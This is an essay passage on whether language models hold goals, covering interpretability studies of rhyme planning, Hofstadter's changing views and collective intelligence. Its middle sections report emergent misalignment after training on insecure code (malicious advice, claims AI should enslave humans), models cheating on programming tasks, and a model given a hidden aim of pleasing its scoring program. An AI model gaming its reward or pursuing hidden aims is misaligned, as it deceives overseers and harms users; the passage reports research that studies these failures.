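Some of the best evidence of an aim inside a model comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Since such models produce one word at a time, it could have begun the line without a planned ending and selected a rhyme only at the last word. The researchers expected to find this.

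To trace what happened, the researchers used 30 million features to build a stand-in for many of the network's units, and trained it to reproduce the units' activity. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then traced which features had led to a particular word. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they tested their explanations by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

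Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. The rest of the line usually changed to fit that word. In one poem, a line about the peaceful night became one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

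Unlike a homing torpedo, which steers only by the sound reaching it now, this network represented a word before it appeared, and the representation helped produce the word. Newell and Simon's followers expected to find this kind of representation in a system with goals.

The method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the stand-in didn't capture them or because the model doesn't always plan. Tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads draw on some words and not others.

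Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 openly available models. For example, they took a model's average activity at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted its average activity at the end of lines rhyming with "sick". They then added this difference to the model's activity only at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line ended with the new rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymed.

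The researchers also tested whether the change affected the words before the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Even with nothing left to rhyme with, the model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, normally continued a line that began "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "light", it continued with "bathed in a golden light". In four examples from this model, copying the altered activity of just two attention heads into an unaltered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next word.

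However, in most of the models, this intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line. It might have changed the network's record of the sound it had just read, which the model could use to produce each later word without planning a particular ending. The evidence from Claude is stronger because the word "rabbit" wasn't in the text. Maar and colleagues avoided this difficulty in another test, where pushing a model towards answering a question with "heart" instead of "eye" made it more likely to choose "a" over "an" before it had produced the noun. They found this kind of effect in all 23 models.

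### Narrow training that changed a model's character

A plan for a rhyme lasts for one line, but training can also give a model lasting tendencies that affect its behavior across many subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. They named the effect "emergent misalignment". In the extended version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% in some cases.

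The same flawed code did not have this broad effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The effect seems to have depended on the kind of character the examples implied, since someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's programs probably has other bad intentions too.

Other researchers linked the change to a few internal directions. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after similar training. The most influential feature was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Activating it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the altered model reduced them. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction associated with misalignment in one altered version of a smaller model. Removing the same direction from other versions, trained on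 different harmful examples, greatly reduced their misaligned answers too.

A likely explanation is that the models had already learned how villains talk from their original training text. Training can easily make sabotaged code more probable by strengthening this pattern, which also makes other kinds of villainy more probable. The activity cycles in Cole's simulated ant colonies spread similarly, as a side effect of a rule that was useful for something else. Later in 2025, Anthropic found more evidence for this explanation. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also behaved worse in other ways. Telling them during training that this cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other bad behavior, although they still cheated.

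Krakauer and colleagues would probably not call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This objection applies only partly to emergent misalignment, because nobody rewarded the models for wanting to enslave people. However, the original training text contained many villains, so the further training may have selected a character that was already available. The experiments show that these directions have a strong influence, but not that they screen off the rest of the network, as Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence.

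### An aim and a habit in the same model

The plan for "rabbit" resembles the stored goal in the General Problem Solver (GPS). When "rabbit" is replaced with "green", the model writes the rest of the line toward a different ending, so the plan is a separable goal, at least until the line ends. This supports the view that purposeful systems contain representations of their goals.

But the "rabbit" pattern is activity across many units, and it directly sets off other patterns, such as the one for comparisons. Nobody typed "rabbit" into a list of goals, and no separate program reads the pattern and decides what to do, so it is very close to an active symbol. The rhyme experiments therefore support the program view of what a goal does, and Hofstadter's view of what a goal is made of and how it acts. They also fit Smolensky's position, since he expected symbols to be approximate descriptions of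 what many units do together.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model in which aims and habits were mixed. Other researchers had deliberately given it a hidden aim of getting high scores from the automatic scoring program used in its training. It had been trained on invented reports that this program gave higher scores to, for example, recipes with chocolate and poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training rewarded the model for adding chocolate but never for adding extra verses, yet it began to do both.

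A feature that represented the scoring program's supposed preferences was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one case when the same questions appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, when the model suggested chocolate for a soup, most of the influence towards that answer came from pathways that didn't involve these features, although suppressing the features still changed the answer to vegetables.

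The extra verses therefore depended mainly on a general aim that researchers could partly switch off. Adding chocolate had also become a habit with its own causes, so removing the aim might leave much of the habit in place. If Hofstadter's picture is right, we would expect many such habits, with no single place to edit them. Current methods are better at finding aims that form one readable pattern, so the published successes probably make models look more like GPS than they are.

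### Hofstadter's changing verdicts

At first, Hofstadter did not think language models vindicated his ideas. In June 2022, he published an article in *The Economist* about nonsensical questions that he and David Bender had asked OpenAI's GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave an exact time. Hofstadter saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's fluency. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) includes him among the participants in an email debate who were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

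Readers of a forum post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, repeated this kind of test but warned GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense. The model dismissed a question about how "a poppycock" can reveal "its inner confabulation", but in some trials it also dismissed a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents. One reader pointed out that the warning makes the test much easier. If one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense, the evidence must favour nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 to make it 80% likely that a question is nonsense. If the warning raises the expected share to one in three, 8 to 1 is enough. This was a good defence of Hofstadter's test, but ChatGPT, released later that year, reportedly handled his original questions without any warning.

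By the following summer, Hofstadter had changed his mind. In a June 2023 podcast, transcribed in the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He felt that models such as GPT-4 had something that might merit the word "I". He was especially surprised because activity in these networks flows only from the first layer to the last, and he had never thought "deep thinking" could come from such a system. This made him wonder whether the human mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

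Some readers of the transcript replied that language models do contain a loop, because each word a model produces becomes part of its next input. One compared this to a form of amnesia in which a person forgets every thought after each word and remembers only what they have said aloud. The rhyme experiments suggest that this comparison overstates the forgetting, since later words depended on a plan that had not appeared in the text. Attention heads can use earlier activity as well as earlier text. This still isn't the churning activity that Hofstadter had in mind, because nothing later in the line can revise the activity at the line break.

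Hofstadter sounded more sceptical in a letter to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the letter in July 2025 in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. Hofstadter found the chatbots' remarks about consciousness glib and empty. He blamed the reader's belief on the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent text, which is named after a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death.

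The letter may be consistent with what he said in 2023. On the podcast, he was mainly concerned with how capable the models had become, and the letter is about whether certain passages were evidence of consciousness. A model could solve very hard problems and still write empty prose about its own awareness.

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) argues that language models have refuted a different part of Hofstadter's thinking. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that intelligence would depend on "strange loops", in which a system comes to represent and refer to itself. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference into language models. They can discuss themselves, just as they can discuss plate tectonics, because they learned to predict text about everything. He thinks the ideas that succeeded were about prediction and compression.

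Aaronson concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could say that a strange loop emerges during training, since the book never required anyone to engineer one. He doubts that people who hadn't grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. One test of its usefulness would be to look for features that represent the model itself and see whether changing them alters its behaviour on many unrelated tasks. Aaronson's objection to strange loops doesn't apply to the ant colony. Networks do carry meaning in patterns across many simple parts, without a central manipulator, as Hofstadter thought brains did.

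### Intelligence as collective throughout

Agüera y Arcas goes further than Hofstadter and argues that intelligence is collective at every scale, from cells to societies. In his account, intelligence is largely prediction, and larger minds form when smaller predictors come to depend on one another. He sees the brain as one such collective, with no part in charge of the rest.

Agüera y Arcas's main example in the Antikythera chapter is eye movement. He says that the visual cortex and the region that moves the eyes each use signals from the other to predict their own future activity, rather than the visual cortex choosing where to look and directing the eyes there. Signals about an upcoming eye movement help the visual cortex predict its activity because the image will shift, and signals about where something interesting is help the other region because the eyes are likely to turn there.

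This account predicts that motor regions should send signals about movement to the rest of the brain as well as receive them, and they do. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that if you close one eye and gently press on the lid of the other, the world seems to move, but it stays still when you move your eye normally. The usual explanation is that a normal movement comes with such a signal, which lets the visual system allow for the movement, and the push of a finger doesn't. However, this signal would also be useful in a brain with a boss, so it isn't strong evidence against one.

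Agüera y Arcas also argues that if a boss existed, removing it should "turn the lights out". Yet surgeons in the mid-twentieth century destroyed or disconnected parts of many patients' frontal lobes, sometimes with surprisingly subtle effects. Two of them claimed in 1942 that only 14% of their 200 patients were worse afterwards. Agüera y Arcas rightly distrusts their figures, and other patients died or were severely disabled. Such damage can also impair planning, which suggests that the frontal lobes have unusual influence over other brain regions, even if they aren't the whole self.

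Elsewhere in the book, he describes an experiment on how purposeful parts might arise. He and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with short strings of random code, then repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program, and separated them again. After millions of these encounters, programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over. Nobody wrote those programs or rewarded copying, but the researchers did supply an important ingredient, an instruction for copying a single character, much as Copycat's designers supplied its concepts.

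A single language model fits his account less well than a brain does. In his account, each brain region makes its own predictions, which makes the regions useful to each other. In a language model, only the last layer makes a prediction, the next word, and backpropagation adjusts all the layers to improve it. A network in which each part learned from its own errors would be a better example of collective intelligence. Comparing it with an ordinary network of the same size would show how much training all the layers on one prediction contributes.
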